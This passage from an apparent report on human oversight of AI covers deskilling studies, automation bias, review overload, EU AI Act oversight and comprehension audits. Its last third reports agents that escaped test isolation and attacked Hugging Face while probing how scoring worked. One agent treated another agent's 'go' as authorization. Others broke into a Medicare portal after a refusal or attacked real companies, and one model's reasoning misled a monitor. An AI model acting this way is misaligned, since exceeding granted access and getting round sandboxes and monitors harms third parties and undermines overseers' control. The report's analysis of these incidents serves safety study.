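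However, other things changed at the clinics. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, the clinics took more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may find fewer adenomas, and the new patients may have had fewer to find. The researchers adjusted for age, but only by separating patients under 60 from older ones. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, adds that the season could have affected the results. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed.

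Three months is also a short time for doctors with an average of nearly 28 years' experience to lose a skill. Budzyń and colleagues think constant use of AI may make doctors less motivated and less focused when they work without it. If so, the doctors were paying less attention, and their attention might recover quickly.

In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) looked for a lasting loss of skill. Thirteen Norwegian doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. The researchers counted polyps (growths of any kind) at least 5 mm across instead of adenomas. The table shows the share of examinations in which doctors found at least one growth.

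| Doctors | Unaided, before AI | With AI | Unaided, afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 experienced, Poland | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| 6 experienced, Norway | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 less experienced, Norway | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The Norwegian doctors' unaided results did not change significantly between the first phase and the last. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish decline may fade once doctors stop using AI altogether. That would reassure a hospital that gave up AI for good, but a dam operator whose software fails during a storm is more like the Polish doctors, who kept switching between working with AI and without it.

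The Norwegian result also does not rule out a substantial loss. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall from 28 per cent to about 23 per cent, nearly as large as the Polish one. The less experienced doctors reached the last phase an average of 17 months after the first, so extra practice may have hidden any harm. Three of them did 25 examinations or fewer in that phase.

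Other reassuring studies have similar weaknesses. Pedersen and colleagues describe one by Okumura and colleagues in which detection without AI did not decline over three years, but the doctors may have improved for other reasons. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that doctors who trained with AI did better in later examinations than doctors who trained without it, but the comparison covers only six doctors.

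### People learning with AI

The evidence of harm is stronger for people who are still learning. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) randomly assigned 52 programmers to learn a new Python library (a collection of ready-made code) with or without an AI assistant. Each programmer had up to 35 minutes for two short tasks, and the assistant could write correct code for both. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

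On a 27-point scale, the programmers who had used AI scored 4.15 points lower than those who had not. Shen and Tamkin describe the gap as 17 per cent, although 4.15 is about 15 per cent of 27. On average, using AI did not save a significant amount of time. The gap was widest on debugging, the skill of finding and diagnosing errors in code, which people need to check an AI system's work. The programmers without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them themselves.

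Some AI users learned much more than others. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the users into six groups.

| How people used the AI | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed their own errors | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
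| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked a few questions, then had it write everything | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it find errors or check the code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |

These groups are tiny, and people chose their own approach, so the high scorers may have been more motivated or more able to begin with. The quiz came straight after the tasks, so it does not measure what people would know after months on the job. Shen and Tamkin expect AI agents to harm learning more than the chat assistant in their study did, because users of agents spend less time working out what to ask, but they did not test this.

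A larger experiment suggests that design can prevent much of the harm. Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, gave nearly a thousand Turkish high-school pupils an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot for mathematics practice, a version that offered hints instead of answers, or no AI. The ordinary chatbot raised practice scores by 48 per cent and the hint-giving version by 127 per cent. In a later exam without AI, pupils who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17 per cent lower than those who had practised without it. Pupils who had received hints largely avoided this loss, but they did no better than those who had practised without AI.

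*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports a similar pattern with logic puzzles. When AI help cost less, people asked for it more often, and those who asked did worse once it was gone. The people who asked may have found the puzzles harder to begin with, so this comparison is weaker evidence than one based on random assignment.

Outside the laboratory, *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) follows 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming practice and contests, from 2018 to 2025. Ordinary users whose practice records showed stronger signs of AI use improved more slowly, but this pattern did not hold for users linked to teams in two elite competitions. One explanation is that competitions without AI select people who use it to practise more effectively instead of letting it do the practice.

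*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) cautions that current evidence does not prove that AI is eroding learning on a large scale. Experiments can measure what people learn, but only in small groups. Data on millions of AI users show how people apply the skills they have, but not whether they are gaining new ones. A dam authority has the same difficulty with a new operator because, as long as the software works, the authority's records look much the same whether or not the operator is learning the job.

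### Errors that become harder to notice

Skilled people can miss an error if they are not looking for one, as radiologists did in the earlier mammography study when they saw wrong suggestions. Budzyń and colleagues cite two experiments that suggest why. In one, doctors' eyes moved less during colonoscopies with AI. In the other, doctors reading mammograms detected less when they merely expected AI support.

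Better software can make this problem worse, because errors become so rare that people stop expecting them. Suppose an operator notices 80 per cent of the software's errors and mistakenly doubts 2 per cent of its correct recommendations. The table shows the results for 1,000 recommendations.

| | Software wrong 10% of the time | Software wrong 0.1% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Errors the operator notices | 80 | 0.8 |
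| Correct recommendations the operator doubts | 18 | 20 |
| Share of the operator's doubts that are justified | 82% | 4% |

With the better software, about 24 of every 25 doubts are mistaken. An operator who learns from experience will start to ignore those doubts, and may then miss a real error. The better software is still safer by a simple count, since the operator would miss at most one error in 1,000 recommendations, compared with 20 before. It is more dangerous only if the remaining errors do far more damage than the ones it has eliminated.

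Language models also present invented facts as fluently and confidently as true ones, as Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*. A broken river gauge may show an impossible reading, but a language model's false summary of the gauges can read just like an accurate one. In one example from the paper, lawyers submitted a court brief citing six cases that did not exist, which they could have discovered by looking the cases up.

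An AI agent's work is harder to check than a citation. Mitchell and colleagues note that an agent may invent the result of a step or write a report that conceals a failure. A long plan or piece of code may also have no single correct version to compare it with.

It is unclear whether people are becoming more careless with AI. Ibrahim and colleagues had three language models sort 1,339 reports in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms and failures. They found that the number of incidents involving overreliance has grown since 2015. But these incidents have long made up a substantial share of the total, so much of the increase may reflect wider use of AI.

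### More output than people can review

People can lose the ability to check AI's work long before it becomes too difficult for them to understand. An operator who needs ten minutes to check a release plan and has two hours a day for checking can review 12 plans a day. If the software starts producing 120 plans a day, each no harder to understand than before, the operator can either check one in ten properly or glance at each for a minute.

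In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) argue that AI developers have already reached this stage. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google say AI writes at least three-quarters of their new code. Bodkin and colleagues examined leading open-source AI projects and found that the amount of code had risen while human reviewers wrote fewer comments per line. The comment rate was far lower for accounts that run fleets of AI agents. They also quote an OpenAI researcher who says he barely looks at raw code any more.

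The number of comments is an imperfect measure of attention, since a reviewer can read code carefully and have nothing to say. Reviewers also don't need to read everything, because they can concentrate on the riskiest changes, use automatic tests for the rest and have one AI system check another. But tests catch only the failures that somebody thought to test for, and two AI systems may miss the same errors. So the people in charge still have to understand the work well enough to decide what needs a closer look.

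### Judgement in a crisis

A crisis gives people less time to check an AI's output and changes what they take in. Comes, a professor at Delft University of Technology, argues in *Sensemaking AI* (2026), based on earlier research, that time pressure and high stakes lead decision-makers to overlook information, discard it or fail to act on it. People in a crisis are also working out what kind of problem they have, and their goals may change along with their understanding.

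AI can help by sorting thousands of messages, but it then influences which facts people notice. During a flood, an AI summary might put the river forecast at the top and an inspector's report of water seeping through the levee on the fourth page. An operator with an hour might read that far, but one with ten minutes is likely to consider only river levels and never ask whether the levee will hold. That operator could make the wrong decision even if the forecast is accurate.

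Cheng and Houben (2026), in *Who's Sense is This?*, worry about the moment when people's ideas are still vague and an AI system offers a clear explanation. They cite research on people working together, in which an insight that arrived too early drew others towards it before they had checked its quality. They suspect that AI has a similar effect but present no data of their own.

Comes reviewed 101 articles on human-centred AI, a field that aims to keep people in control of AI systems. She concludes that the field pays too little attention to time pressure, moral dilemmas and groups whose members keep changing. Good results from a calm experiment with one person and one AI system may therefore not hold during a flood, when an operator, a mayor and rescue crews have to coordinate. Her warning is plausible, but it is based on research into how people behave in crises, not on a trial of AI during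 a crisis.

### What the law asks and what oversight needs

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them. According to Mitchell and colleagues, overseers must be able to watch for anomalies, interpret the output, stay alert to their own tendency to rely on it too much, and override or reverse what the system does. They must also be able to understand the system's capabilities and limits, though Bodkin and colleagues note that the Act does not clearly specify how much they must understand.

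The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The National Law Review reports the new dates in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) sets out what such oversight would need. Its standard for effective oversight is that it makes harm less likely or less severe. At the least demanding level, people take over when the AI fails. At the next, they also notice its errors and decide whether to overrule it. At the most demanding, they overrule bad output and accept good output reliably enough to achieve synergy, which most of the experiments in the previous section did not find.

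Monitoring does little good without the power to intervene. An operator who sees that a release is wrong but needs an absent director's permission to stop it cannot prevent the harm. Gaube and colleagues warn that such arrangements create an illusion of control. They want organizations to choose overseers deliberately, train them, give them enough time and define their responsibilities. The software should also show how uncertain it is and alert overseers when something looks wrong.

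They also divide oversight into at least three layers, because one person cannot see every kind of problem:

- In real time, the dam operator can stop a single bad release.
- Over weeks or months, an engineer can compare many forecasts with the river's actual height and find, for example, that the software always underestimates floods after a wet spring.
- A compliance officer can check whether the authority is following the law and its contracts, and can demand changes.

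The second layer partly solves the problem of volume, since an engineer can find a pattern without reading every recommendation, but it cannot stop the first bad release. Specialists developed the framework at a seminar and illustrate it with examples from several fields, but they do not report a trial. Its focus on results does reveal a weakness in relying on design rules alone, because a dam authority could buy software with clear displays and a stop button and still not know whether its overseers had ever prevented any harm.

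### Regular practice without AI

Having people work without AI from time to time, the most obvious remedy for lost skill, may not be enough. In the Polish study, doctors still did nearly half of their examinations without AI after it was introduced, yet their unaided detection fell. If AI caused that fall, regular unaided work was not enough to prevent it. A dam authority that switches off its software one day a month therefore can't be sure that its operators will keep their skills.

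None of the colonoscopy studies varied the amount of unaided practice to see how much doctors need. Yuichi Mori, who worked on both the Polish and Norwegian studies, told Scientific American that there is no established solution to deskilling. Unaided days are still useful as a test, but supervisors would have to watch closely for AI use. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35 per cent of the programmers who were not supposed to use AI used it anyway, and in the second about 25 per cent did so despite explicit warnings.

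Better evidence supports tools that make learners do more of the thinking. Bastani and colleagues compared their hint-giving tutor with both an ordinary chatbot and no AI. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) reports that feedback prompting people to reflect on their own thinking led them to delegate less of it to a language model. Doing more of the thinking should help people keep a skill, but only a later test without AI can show whether it does.

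### Comprehension audits

Bodkin and colleagues propose comprehension audits, which test people's understanding directly. Independent auditors choose an important piece of work, such as an experiment or a change to an AI system's training, and question the people responsible for it, as in an oral thesis defence. The team can't use AI during the questioning. They must know the design and the behaviour of the code thoroughly, and be familiar with the main findings. They don't have to explain an AI model's behaviour beyond what the field already understands.

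Someone on the team would have to understand each key aspect of the work, though no one person would have to understand them all. A team that failed the test would have to pause that work, and any release that depends on it, until it passed. After repeated failures, the organization would suspend the team's right to release anything and withdraw the affected releases. Teams could appeal a result.

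Auditing a sample takes less effort than auditing everything, and it works best when poor understanding is widespread. If a team doesn't understand one in five pieces of its work, ten random audits have an 89 per cent chance of finding at least one of those pieces. The chance falls to 18 per cent if the team doesn't understand one in fifty. Choosing the most important work to audit would improve the odds of finding poor understanding where a failure would do the most damage.

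Bodkin and colleagues propose the audits but do not report a trial of them. They cite a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked automated advice more carefully, so audits could plausibly help. But a team might memorize an AI-written explanation the night before an audit, and someone who can explain a design may still overlook an error in it. A trial could address both doubts by planting errors in many teams' work, auditing half the teams without notice, and comparing how many errors each half found.

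### Committing to a view first

Another remedy is an interface that hides the AI's answer until people have recorded their own. Cheng and Houben's argument about early explanations supports this, as does the tendency Mitchell and colleagues describe for people to agree with a recommendation they see first.

The available evidence suggests that such an interface would make people less likely to give up correct answers but more likely to keep wrong ones. In the seven medical studies described earlier, doctors made their own diagnoses before seeing the AI's, and across four of those studies they kept wrong diagnoses far more often than they gave up correct ones. Those studies did not randomly assign other doctors to see the AI's answer first, so they cannot show how much the order mattered.

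Recording a view first also takes time. A few extra minutes matter little for a seasonal plan or a routine gate setting. During a flood, an authority might let operators skip the step to act faster, but that would remove a safeguard when they were most likely to overlook something.

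## Whether AI agents given wide access stay within their instructions

Interfaces that make people commit to a view before seeing the AI's answer depend on a person seeing each decision before it takes effect. When an AI agent acts by itself, a decision may take effect before anyone sees it, so it matters much more whether the agent stays within its instructions.

This question is pressing for Grisogono's system because she wants it to have almost unrestricted access. She thinks it needs this access to keep testing its model of a changing problem, quickly and in many places at once. She acknowledges that this conflicts with the safeguard of limiting what an AI system can reach. She says developers must find other ways to keep the system serving human interests, but adds that defining those interests is itself a wicked problem.

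### Four levels of access to a power grid

Supply on a power grid has to match demand from second to second. Suppose a grid company wants an AI agent to help prevent blackouts on hot evenings, and one idea is to offer households a discount for charging their cars later. The table shows what the agent could do at each level of access.

| Level of access | What the agent can do | What the company gives up |
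|---|---|---|
| Reading data | Forecast demand and notice an overheating transformer | Advice on what to do about either |
| Recommending | Propose which power stations to run, or a discount to test | Evidence about any plan the operators don't try |
| Acting with approval | Carry out a plan or test once an operator agrees | Responses within seconds, and more tests than operators can check |
| Acting alone | Respond at once and run tests day and night | The chance to stop a mistake before it takes effect |

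An operator who needs five minutes to check each proposed discount can approve at most 96 in an eight-hour shift. An agent acting without approval could try 1,000 versions in one evening and identify by morning which ones worked. It could also cut off a resident who depends on medical equipment before anyone noticed the home was in the test.

A system can act alone without having wide access. Power grids have long used protective relays, simple devices that disconnect a faulty line in a fraction of a second without human approval. Engineers can trust a relay partly because it can't do anything else. Grisogono's system would act quickly and reach many other systems, so its safety would depend much more on its judgement.

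A limit on an agent's access needs something to enforce it. If a company tells an agent only to read data, but a software flaw would let it change settings, the limit holds only as long as the agent follows its instructions. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed cases in which agents went further than their developers intended.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into software. In the test, called ExploitGym, each agent had to exploit a known flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden piece of data. OpenAI left off many of the safeguards it uses in its products to measure the models' full ability. It intended the agents to work separately and without internet access.

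According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents found ways to leave messages for one another and to reach the internet. They then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They ran their own code on dozens of its servers, took full control of one and obtained some private data. They also gained administrator access to a group of OpenAI's own research computers.

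METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents exchanged messages and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had to rely on AI agents for much of the reading. They describe these agents as often unreliable, so the details are less certain than the main events.

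Impossible tasks seem to have caused much of the trouble. The 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93 per cent of the tasks that the agents discussed came from those 198. The agents soon worked out how to produce the hidden data without doing the task, but they assumed that the scoring program would check how they had obtained it. METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. OpenAI's version of the program did not check how they had obtained the data, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

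Some agents noted in their written reasoning that the attack was probably outside their task, but took part anyway. One was reluctant to run unauthorized code until another agent posted "go" with a six-minute deadline, which the first agent treated as authorization. Others refused to join. This suggests that when a company runs many agents together, one may accept another's message as an instruction from the people in charge.

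In updates to its first disclosure, OpenAI (2026) reported that it had shut down the main model involved and restricted access to it. It also paused some training, isolated its test environments more thoroughly and began training models to stop when a task is impossible. It now requires automatic monitoring of its more capable models' reasoning whenever they use tools in training or tests. After the most serious alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

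### The Medicare statistics portal

Another OpenAI agent had a much more ordinary job, researching public spending on medicine in Australia. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the case from documents the government gave to parliament in November. On 19 June, the agent failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance system.

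The agent obtained non-public data and read some of the portal's internal files and settings. It also created a small test file on the government server, although its task required only reading. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records. In an earlier Information Age article, *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles called the impact "relatively minor".

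In October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary committee that the company now monitors models in real time during tests, with an alarm for unexpected internet use. He said this had allowed OpenAI to tell the state of New South Wales within 48 hours about another case of improper access, according to Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026).

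### Anthropic's misconfigured tests

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes what the company found when it reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic had asked its Claude models to break into fictional companies and retrieve hidden data. It had told the models they had no internet access, but they did have access because of a misunderstanding with an outside testing firm.

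In one incident, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as its fictional target, and reached a database containing several hundred rows of the company's data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software library, and 15 real systems installed it. An internal research model looked through about 9,000 possible targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped when it identified the company as real. When Anthropic later reran that model from points in the same transcript, it usually continued the attack, so it may have been luck that it stopped the first time.

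Anthropic at first considered these incidents closer to operational failures than to model failures. It changed its view after a fuller assessment, in which it also disclosed a fourth incident, from January. The company now says the models were reckless and interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing. When researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 incident with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model still took harmful actions and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

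Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate incident in which Mythos 5 took a series of unauthorized actions on the internet during a test by the UK AI Security Institute. The misunderstanding about internet access also can't explain this incident, because the institute had deliberately given the model access.

Anthropic paused its cybersecurity tests and built a program that blocks attempts to leave a test environment, ends the task and alerts a person. It now asks outside testers to verify before each test that the environment is sealed, and to check that the task can be solved. Testers should also write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access", because the first is still a clear instruction if someone has left a connection open by mistake.

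### How long discovery took

| Incident | Date of the breach | When the developer found it | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents at Hugging Face | From 11 July | 20 July | 9 days |
| OpenAI agent at Medicare | 19 June | By 12 August | Up to 54 days |
| Earliest of Anthropic's first three incidents | April | 24 July | About three months |
| Anthropic's fourth incident | January | August at the earliest | More than six months |

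Hugging Face itself detected and stopped the attack. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI learned that it was responsible when it asked for some access credentials to be cancelled and was told they already had been. In late May, an OpenAI team had seen agents exchanging messages and using the internet without permission, but the people who handled a related security problem in early July did not understand how serious this was.

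The other organizations were less alert. Australia's systems missed the Medicare breach, and the two companies Anthropic initially managed to reach had not noticed theirs. A letter published by the office of US Rep. Casar argues that nothing in Anthropic's account suggests Anthropic's own systems would ever have caught the first three incidents.

In November, Australia's government accepted more than 15 recommendations from a review of the Medicare case. AI companies will have to report immediately when a model acts outside their control. Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI* reports that a new regulator will independently evaluate models and be able to impose penalties, under legislation planned for 2027.

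A duty to report an incident helps only once the developer knows about it. OpenAI emailed the Australian agency on 10 September, 83 days after the breach. OpenAI had not recorded the incident for the first 54 of those days, so immediate reporting would have saved only the remaining 29. The agency's handling added to the delay. Its staff first saw the email the next afternoon, and the prime minister's office did not hear of the breach until nine days after OpenAI sent the email.

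Better monitoring could shorten the first delay. OpenAI says its current system for monitoring models' reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But the company improved that system using what it had learned from the attack, so it may do less well on a different kind of failure. One of Anthropic's new monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led the monitor, too, to treat the internet as simulated. Anthropic reports that its program for blocking actions before they take effect reliably catches such behaviour.

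### From test environments to public systems

None of these agents was managing a public system, and most had been told to attack something as part of a test. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use. Its wider search of about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to cybersecurity, found no other incident as severe. That is reassuring, but agents in a sealed environment can do little harm outside it, so the search does not show how often agents with wide access would exceed their instructions.

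Ordinary safeguards would also have helped. In a test OpenAI designed after the attack, adding the instructions and surrounding software it uses in ChatGPT made models over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure. But if, for example, safeguards cut break-outs from one run in ten to one in 1,000, a grid company whose agents ran 1,000 tasks a day could still expect about one break-out a day. Real grid work should give agents far less reason to break out than a hacking test does, but nobody has published a break-out rate for such work.

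The Medicare case is the best reason to think the problem extends beyond hacking tests. The agent had a task like those a health ministry might assign, and it got around a refusal that a human researcher would probably have accepted. However, the agent was an internal model without the usual public safeguards, and this is only one case. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler wrote that the disclosures OpenAI and Anthropic made in July did not establish an industry pattern but meant the risk was no longer hypothetical. According to The Decoder, METR's *Frontier Risk Report* documents dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies.

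Complex problems may also recreate one of the conditions behind the Hugging Face attack, a task the agent cannot complete. A government might ask an agent to prevent all blackouts without raising prices or building anything, which may be as impossible as the unsolved ExploitGym tasks. An agent that keeps trying could look for data or controls that its operators had refused it. Newer models may be better at stopping. In Anthropic's simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for two newer models. Anthropic is unsure how well these figures predict behaviour outside a simulation.

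Stopping an agent is also much easier in a test, which OpenAI can end with little disruption to anyone else. A grid company that paused its agent during a heatwave would need operators or simpler software ready to balance supply and demand within seconds, and if Bainbridge is right, the operators might be out of practice. A rule that allows 30 minutes to investigate an alarm would also be too slow for a fault that can black out a region in minutes.

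### What narrower tools can cover

A grid company could avoid much of this risk by using forecasting models instead of agents, because a forecasting model can be wrong but can't log in to another organization's computers. Much of the practical benefit described earlier, including better hurricane track forecasts and earlier flood payments in Nigeria, came from such models. Conventional software could then use the forecasts to choose from a fixed list which power stations to run.

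Grisogono replies that specialized AI works best in well-defined areas with plenty of training data. She would use it for parts of her system, but managing a complex problem also requires connecting those parts. For example, separate forecasts of demand, river levels and gas supplies might each be accurate while nobody notices that one drought threatens all three. This is a good argument for broader models, but not necessarily for wider access. A language model with no outside connection could compare the three forecasts if someone supplied them. Forethought's proposed treaty auditor would likewise read all of a country's relevant records but send out only its answers.

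Some of the proposed uses do need an outside connection. A forecasting model can't offer households different discounts to see how they respond. During an epidemic, it can't ask hundreds of hospitals each day for information that no database contains. It can't negotiate with a neighbouring grid for emergency power, or act within seconds on a combination of faults that nobody foresaw.

People could still approve many of these actions when a problem develops slowly. Waiting a week for permission to test a new way of planting forests matters little when trees take decades to grow. Restricting access does the most harm when events move quickly and nobody can list the useful responses in advance, as in an epidemic or a spreading blackout.

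For some problems that need a fast response, a company could let an agent act alone within narrow limits. The grid agent might change discounts by up to 5 per cent for no more than 1,000 households at a time, with a separate control system rejecting any other command. The company would need to test that control system against agents trying to get past it, because OpenAI had also tested its environment and its agents still reached Hugging Face from it.
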